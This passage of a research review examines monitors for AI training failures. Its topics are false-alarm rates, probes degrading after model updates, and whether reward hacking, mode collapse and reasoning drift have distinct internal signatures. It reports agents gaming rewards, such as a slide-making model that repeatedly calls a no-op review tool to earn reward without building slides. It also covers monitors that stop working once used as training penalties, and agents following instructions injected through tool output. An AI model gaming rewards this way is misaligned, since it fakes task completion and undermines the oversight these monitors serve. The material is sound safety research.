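AUROC summarises a monitor's performance over all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one. Gao tested whether hidden states could predict when an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen beforehand for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds intended to give 10%.

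Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, and so considers this test too small to be conclusive. Hidden states substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two other settings. This test's result is still a good reason to report how many failures a monitor catches at the threshold it actually uses.

False alarms also become more likely when a monitor runs repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 40% over 10 checks and 64% over 20. A developer who tests 20 checkpoints should expect most healthy runs to produce a false alarm.

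Even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hacks and raises false alarms on 5% of sound answers, and 1 answer in 100 is a hack. Among 10,000 answers:

- 100 are hacks, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 9,900 are sound, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. If half the answers were hacks, as in many test sets, 95% of the alarms would be correct. To make half the alarms correct when 1% of answers are hacks, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

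The share of alarms that are correct can depend more on how often failures occur than on the detector. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the other runs. Because 8.1% of all runs were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were correct. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced about 12 false alarms for every correct one when 2% of runs were attacks.

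Whether it is good enough that 16% of flagged answers are hacks depends on what happens after an alarm. The detector is useful if a person or a stronger model reviews the flagged answers, because the reviewer has 590 answers to check instead of 10,000, and those include 95 of the 100 hacks. If the alarm stops the model automatically, it interrupts one sound answer in 20.

### How monitors age

A monitor that passes all these tests can still stop working when a developer updates the model, because the hidden states it reads may change. The monitor that Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared before reinforcement learning still worked afterward, but other monitors fail after updates.

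Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether linear probes still work after a model is updated. (This is a different Duan from the one whose team built the loop detector.) Duan trained four kinds of probe on the original Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and ran them on updated versions of the models. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. The tests covered up to twelve updates, six layers and five seeds, totaling 2,520 combinations.

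Duan set the criteria before the full test. A large drop was a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe became unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70. Only probes that started with an AUROC of 0.75 or higher counted.

| Update | Combinations | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
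| LoRA adapter on a quantized model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behavior, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The frequency of large drops also depended on the kind of probe. They affected 57% of the combinations for detecting personal information but only 8% of those for distinguishing unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

The updated model usually still contained the information but represented it differently. In a sample of 42 combinations, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

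Duan also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original hidden states. For a family of updates excluded from the predictors' training, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new model, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64), but the test was limited because it included only two models. A developer could use such predictions to decide which monitors to recheck first, but would still need to run the checks.

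The repair needs no labels. A developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new hidden states h onto the old ones. The developer then applies the original probe to Ah instead of h. In a follow-up test, this method repaired all 111 combinations that needed it.

Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. But the personal-information probes recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, close to their original AUROC. As expected, the repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new hidden states.

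It is less clear that this repair would work for reward hacking. Duan's probes classify prompts, and whether a prompt contains personal information doesn't depend on the model reading it. But a model may start hacking only after an update, so the old model might have no corresponding state to map back to.

A signal can stop tracking the behavior when developers use it directly as a training penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that known hacks no longer set off their monitor after this kind of training. The monitor kept working when they lowered the rewards of flagged answers instead.

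## Whether each failure has its own signature

A warning would be more useful if it also identified the failure, because a developer watching a training run doesn't know in advance which failure to expect, and each one needs a different fix. For example, rewarding varied outputs can counter mode collapse, but it won't close a loophole in a test harness.

Internal signals can show a developer which failure to repair only if each failure has its own signature, a pattern of internal change that occurs with it and not with the others. The rival hypothesis is that hidden states carry one general sign of trouble, whatever the cause. A single monitor could then catch failures that nobody had thought of, but it wouldn't show the developer what to repair. The failures may also share only part of their pattern.

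### A single "about-to-fail" direction

*Goal-Drift Probes* supports the view that different failures share an internal signal. The researchers ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and trained linear probes on its hidden states. The probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, far better than a baseline that used only the agent's behavior. When the researchers separated the failures by type, the probe directions for any two types had a cosine similarity of at least 0.79. They conclude that the agent has a single "about-to-fail" axis.

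The probes remained predictive in several checks. AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above after the researchers removed linear information about the step number, and it averaged 0.99 on kinds of task that were not in the probes' training data. It fell to 0.88–0.91 on runs collected separately with new random seeds, so some of the original score probably came from features specific to the first set of runs.

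A cosine of 0.79 means an angle of about 38 degrees, and perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so 0.79 is far above chance.

Zero may be the wrong baseline for the cosine between two failure directions, though. Suppose each direction points from the average successful run to the average failed run of one type. Three unrelated points in a high-dimensional space form a nearly equilateral triangle, so two directions that start from the same point have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the failures have nothing in common.

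Task difficulty could explain the rest of the similarity between the probes. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises with difficulty, a second with one kind of failure and a third with another. If hard tasks cause both kinds of failure, the probes for them might learn the directions (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). These have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even though they share only the difficulty component.

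Hidden states contain information about difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), researchers trained probes on hidden states from before the model wrote anything. The rank correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values was 0.83 to 0.87 for how hard people find each problem and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for programs, even after adjusting for prompt length. But that test used one attempt per task, so it can't distinguish a hard task from an unlucky attempt. Bulut notes that few such studies control for difficulty.

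Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes that did hardly better than chance at predicting outcomes among coding agents' attempts at the same task. A faulty procedure is unlikely to explain this, because they checked their method with a feature that encoded the outcome, with random noise and with shuffled labels.

One comparison suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the 0.989 in ALFWorld. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict failure from an agent's first few rounds. The probes worked well in a crafting game and on a simulated shopping site, but the signal in ALFWorld was weak enough that the paper used it as a stress test. If difficulty were the only explanation, probes should be able to detect it there from the start. The probes that looked three steps ahead may instead have detected something that developed during the run, though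 the agents may differ too much for a firm conclusion.

A better test would compare attempts at the same task, and it could adapt a control from earlier work. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checked that its probes didn't merely read the position in a chain of thought by training control probes on success labels shuffled among hidden states from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average. Shuffling failure labels among attempts at the same task would control for task difficulty in the same way.

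Even a signal that survives this control may add little to what the text already shows. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question and tested whether a probe could pick the right one from the first 48 tokens. The probe chose correctly in 71% of the 237 pairs, while a simple classifier based on the words in those tokens did so in 76%.

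### Whether a probe for one failure detects another

A probe may not be able to replace another with a similar direction, because their scores also depend on how much the hidden states vary along each part of those directions. For example, the directions (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the three components of the hidden state are independent and vary equally, the two probes' scores also have a correlation of 0.8. If the second and third components have four times the standard deviation of the first, the correlation falls to 0.2. Training a probe on one failure and testing it on another is more direct than comparing directions.

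Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran such a test on a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. When they blocked part of the view, task success fell from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a probe identified the steps before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. The same probe reached only 0.689 on runs that failed when they shook the camera, although both disturbances affect the robot's vision.

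*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports even weaker transfer in a language model. Using hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, they identified a prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999, but their best probe for the model's future behavior reached 0.801. That probe was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of the six combinations of subject areas, a probe trained in one area gave no improvement in the other.

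*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest comparison between different kinds of failure. It covers ordinary reasoning errors and failures provoked with adversarial prompts. Its probes score seven roles that a hidden state can play. Five involve building support for an answer, such as recalling facts or doing calculations, and the other two are committing to an answer and checking it.

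In both Qwen and Llama models, failed runs showed less checking relative to commitment. The changes that each layer's attention and MLP parts made to the support scores were also less consistent with each other. But the exact patterns and their timing varied between model families. The signature therefore seems partly shared rather than universal, and a monitor based on its details might not work on another model.

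### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

Wrong answers may also develop in different ways. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two processes using only next-token probabilities. The model either settles on a wrong approach early (committed failure) or never settles, and signs of trouble accumulate until the end (persistent uncertainty).

To tell them apart, the researchers proceed as follows:

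1. They take the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of each chain of thought.
2. They calculate five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities, and record the mean and maximum of each.
3. They train a logistic regression to predict a wrong answer from these ten numbers.
4. They compare its performance with that of a regression given the whole chain.

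Failures are called committed if an early section of the chain predicts them better than the whole chain does, and the section that predicts best marks the "commitment point". They are called persistent if the whole chain predicts them better than every early section does. The label describes a model's failures on an entire benchmark, not an individual answer.

They classified 14 combinations of model and benchmark as committed and 9 as persistent, and report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. This is weak evidence, because a combination had to show an early advantage to be classified as committed, so all 14 were certain to meet the prediction that they would show one. The same comparison was used to classify the other nine, six of which met their prediction. The average early advantage across the combinations was also only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

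A burst of uncertainty near the start of a chain could produce an early peak even if the model didn't commit to one approach and went on considering others. Suppose a wrong chain contains 50 very uncertain tokens near the start. They make up 12.5% of the first 400 tokens but only 1.25% of the first 4,000, so their effect on the mean shrinks as the chain continues.

Thoria and colleagues argue that a committed model will repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement between repeated samples should be a poor check. They compared this check with single-answer uncertainty on three models. Agreement predicted failure much better in all three, including the one they classified as committed. Its area under the precision–recall curve was about 0.78, against 0.42 for single-answer uncertainty. This measure is harder to inflate than AUROC when failures are rare.

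The two processes may still be real, but neither corresponds to reasoning drift. Thoria and colleagues count every wrong answer as a failure, whether or not the model previously had the right one.

Goal drift may be more than one failure. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates binding drift from commitment drift. In binding drift, the goal and the object it concerns are both still in the agent's context, but the model loses the connection between them. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts. The researchers built a separate repair for each and can switch either one off. This tests the distinction well, because if the two are separate failures, repairing one should leave the other largely unchanged.

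### Two monitors that respond to different faults

Huang and colleagues provide clearer evidence that faults can have distinct signatures, although they studied training faults rather than mode collapse, reward hacking or reasoning drift. Their attention monitor changed about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. They also built a second monitor for a different part of the model, so the two can be compared.

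Coarse rounding in the attention computation can introduce errors that keep pushing the weights in the same direction. The total of these errors grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, while random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with √n. A bias of 0.01 per sample and random errors of size 1 both add up to about 100 after 10,000 samples. After a million samples, the bias adds up to 10,000 and the random errors to about 1,000. The bias therefore comes to dominate, and recent weight changes concentrate in a few directions.

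Huang and colleagues detect this by calculating the effective rank of the weight changes over the last 500 steps. At step 15,000 of the run with the most severe fault, it was 87% of the value in a healthy run. The effective rank of the weights themselves was still 97% of the healthy value, because the accumulated weights obscured the recent change.

The second monitor tracks routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, here 6 of 128. The monitor calculates the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is at most 4.85 nats. High learning rates and small batches can make the router favour a few experts too strongly, which lowers the entropy.

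Each monitor responded mainly to changes in its own part of the model:

| Change to training | Difference in attention monitor | Difference in router monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded attention arithmetic, at step 15,000 | about 13% | under 0.6% |
| No extra term to balance the experts' workloads, over the run | 1.6–1.7% | 15.8–16.1% |

The rows use different calculations, so values can be compared only within a row. The second row also describes a change of setting, which may not be a fault. Even so, if only the attention monitor moved, a developer would have a good idea where to look.

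This worked because Huang and colleagues knew which part of the model each change would affect and designed the monitors accordingly. No such part is known for any of the three failures. When Gan and colleagues repaired their damaged agent, for example, restoring the attention weights helped about as much as restoring the MLP weights.

Reward hacking may have a similar sign in the weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in hacking runs than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. In the attention fault, by contrast, the updates became concentrated in fewer directions. Nobody has shown whether mode collapse also makes the directions change more.

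### One run can show several failures

Even a perfect monitor couldn't assign every run to one failure, because the failures can occur together. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations with 14 tools. One tool, `review_deck`, reported on the slides without changing them. It always returned a success message, which earned 0.01 points, while tools that did useful work could fail and lose points.

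After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of the test presentations. By step 300 it completed none. It took two useful actions and then called `review_deck` on the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000 it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns, earning 0.35 points without making a slide.

This behavior was both reward hacking, because the model earned reward without doing the task, and mode collapse, because it used only one of 14 tools. The version from step 300 arguably also showed goal drift, since it started the task and then abandoned it. An alarm for any of the three would have been correct. But if a developer responded to a mode-collapse alarm by encouraging more varied actions, the model could still earn reward from `review_deck` without doing the task.

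Simple checks were misleading too. The average training reward rose from −0.95 to about −0.1 as the model got worse. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the wide spread of rewards around step 300 as a sign of varied behavior, but testing showed the model was already stuck.

In other runs, one failure comes before another. Verma describes a search agent whose reward reached about 0.50 by step 1,000 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. About 300 steps later, its answers grew until they hit the length limit and the run broke down. Doubling the limit didn't help, and Verma concludes that the reward was the cause. A signal that moved at step 1,200 could count as either a late detection of the hacking or an early warning of the breakdown.

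Repetition is sometimes a form of reward hacking. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model's scores. In one setting, the teacher gave high scores to a few highly repetitive answers, and training made them common. The student recovered when the researchers excluded such answers. Miao and colleagues also counted repetitive answers as hacks, although another researcher might call them repetition loops.

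The same run can meet the definitions of all three failures because each definition compares different things. Reward hacking is defined by comparing two scores, mode collapse by comparing a model's outputs with one another, and reasoning drift by comparing an earlier point with a later one.

### Sorting failures by their scores

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, tries to separate failures by whether the proxy reward and a judge's score rise or fall. The models were about the size of GPT-2, and Claude's ratings of helpfulness stood in for the gold reward. Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. These are the results for the setting with the most reward hacking:

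| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Label | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

In the other 136 comparisons, at least one score didn't change. The four combinations are almost equally common. If both scores had moved at random, each combination would occur 30 times on average, and a count of 37 would not be surprising. The labels may describe individual changes correctly, but they don't show a clear tendency towards hacking.

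Abahana also trained a logistic regression to predict reward hacking at the next checkpoint from measurements at the current one. Its AUROC was 0.821, but only 17% of its alarms were correct. The regression predicted hacking mainly when the judge's current score was high, and more often when the proxy reward was low. Part of this signal may come from chance variation, since unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise, even if the language model hasn't changed.

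The label "optimization collapse" does not depend on how varied the answers are, so it does not mean mode collapse. This scheme would classify the slide agent as reward hacking and miss the narrowing of its actions. A complete classification would need to measure variety separately.

Labels for reasoning failures also overlap. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,546 wrong answers from twelve models. The main categories were reasoning drift, where the model starts correctly but makes a later mistake, and "compositional collapse", where it identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. About half of the answers showed evidence of more than one category.

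The classifier gave each answer the first label that fitted, so the results depended on the order in which it checked the labels. The share labelled reasoning drift ranged from 14.9% to 64.7% across the possible orders. Swapping the order of two checks changed the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. A probe trained on such labels could learn a "signature" that depended partly on the order of the checks.

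When the language model received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with a second group of native speakers on compositional collapse rose from 0.147 to 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two groups of people was similar, at 0.659. Researchers can therefore improve the labels, but they would need to do so before looking for signatures.

### What each signal has shown

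The table below summarises the main signals. "Leads" means the signal changed before the failure or the resulting damage in at least one experiment. "Accompanies" means the signal changed alongside the failure, or its timing is unclear. "Does not discriminate" means the signal failed to separate failing cases from sound ones.

| Signal | Mode collapse | Reward hacking | Reasoning drift |
|---|---|---|---|
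| Output entropy | Leads by about two generations in self-training | Untested alone | Accompanies mistakes on average |
| Mutual information between prompt and reasoning | Leads the fall in success | Untested | Untested |
| Effective rank of hidden states | Does not discriminate: no drop in models stuck on one token | Untested | Untested |
| Probe for repetition loops | Leads by 137–172 tokens in two of three models | Untested | Untested |
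| PRIME joint score | Untested | Leads by about 40 steps | Untested |
| Energy loss | Untested | Accompanies | Untested |
| InfoRM outlier share | Untested | Accompanies | Untested |
| Gradient fingerprints | Untested | Accompanies | Untested |
| Token-by-token hack monitors | Untested | Accompanies | Untested |
| Changing direction of weight updates | Untested | Accompanies | Untested |
| Alarm for falling commitment | Untested | Untested | Does not discriminate: caught one of four lost answers |
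| Reasoning energy | Untested | Untested | Accompanies wrong answers |
| Probe for agent failure | Untested | Untested | Leads by three steps |

Some of these entries rest on indirect measures. In the self-training runs, collapse was dated by general damage to the model. The loop probe detects repetition within a single answer, and the agent probe predicts task failure from any cause.

None of these signals can be called a signature of one failure yet, because that would require evidence that it doesn't also appear during the others. Only output entropy has a result for more than one failure, and 25 of the 39 cells are untested. The PRIME score, for example, might also rise in a model whose outputs are narrowing, if ordinary training on code teaches the model to explain how tests work. Beigi and colleagues found similar final scores (0.60 to 0.65) and hack rates (45% to 50%) in base models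 from three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that the link with hacking isn't limited to one model family, but it doesn't show that the score is specific to hacking.

### An experiment that could decide the question

The most direct test would be to cause each failure in a separate copy of the same model, record the same measures in every copy, and use them to try to predict which failure will follow. No published study appears to have done this. Ding and colleagues compared only two broad kinds of failure. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) is a precedent for this design. Its StabilityBench system disturbs training in four ways and records whether each run recovers or collapses, but it studies instability in general rather than these three failures.

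Researchers could start with one reasoning model and train four groups of copies on the same programming problems:

- For reward hacking, they would leave a loophole in the test harness.
- For mode collapse, they would first fine-tune the model for too long on a few solutions.
- For reasoning drift, they would reward long reasoning and track how often the model loses a correct answer.
- For a healthy comparison, they would use a complete harness and make none of these changes.

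At every checkpoint, researchers would record the hack rate, the variety of the solutions and the share of lost answers, so that each run could receive more than one label. They would also record the internal signals and simple measures such as answer length and the training step. A classifier would then predict the outcome of new runs using only checkpoints from before the first failure. Distinct signatures would be supported if the classifier could predict which failure would occur, whereas a general sign would be supported if it could only separate healthy runs from failing ones.

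But the classifier might learn to recognise the recipe instead of the failure. For example, the overtrained copies would differ from the others before their outputs collapsed. Researchers would therefore need at least two recipes for each failure, one to train the classifier and another to test it. They should also keep runs where a recipe didn't work, because a classifier that predicts the failure in those runs has learned the recipe. Khalifa and colleagues, for instance, showed a Llama model how to cheat, but it hardly ever did.

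When reward hacking and mode collapse occur together, a signal could reflect either one. Researchers could separate them by comparing a loophole that only one fixed trick can exploit, so that hacking also narrows the outputs, with a loophole that many different tricks can exploit. A signal specific to reward hacking should appear in both cases, while a signal of mode collapse should appear only in the first.

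Ten runs for each combination of two recipes and three failures, plus 20 healthy runs, would make 80. *SimHack* averaged 28 GPU hours per run, so 80 runs would take about 2,240 GPU hours, or a quarter of what that study used. Larger models, longer chains of thought or recording gradients would require more GPU hours.
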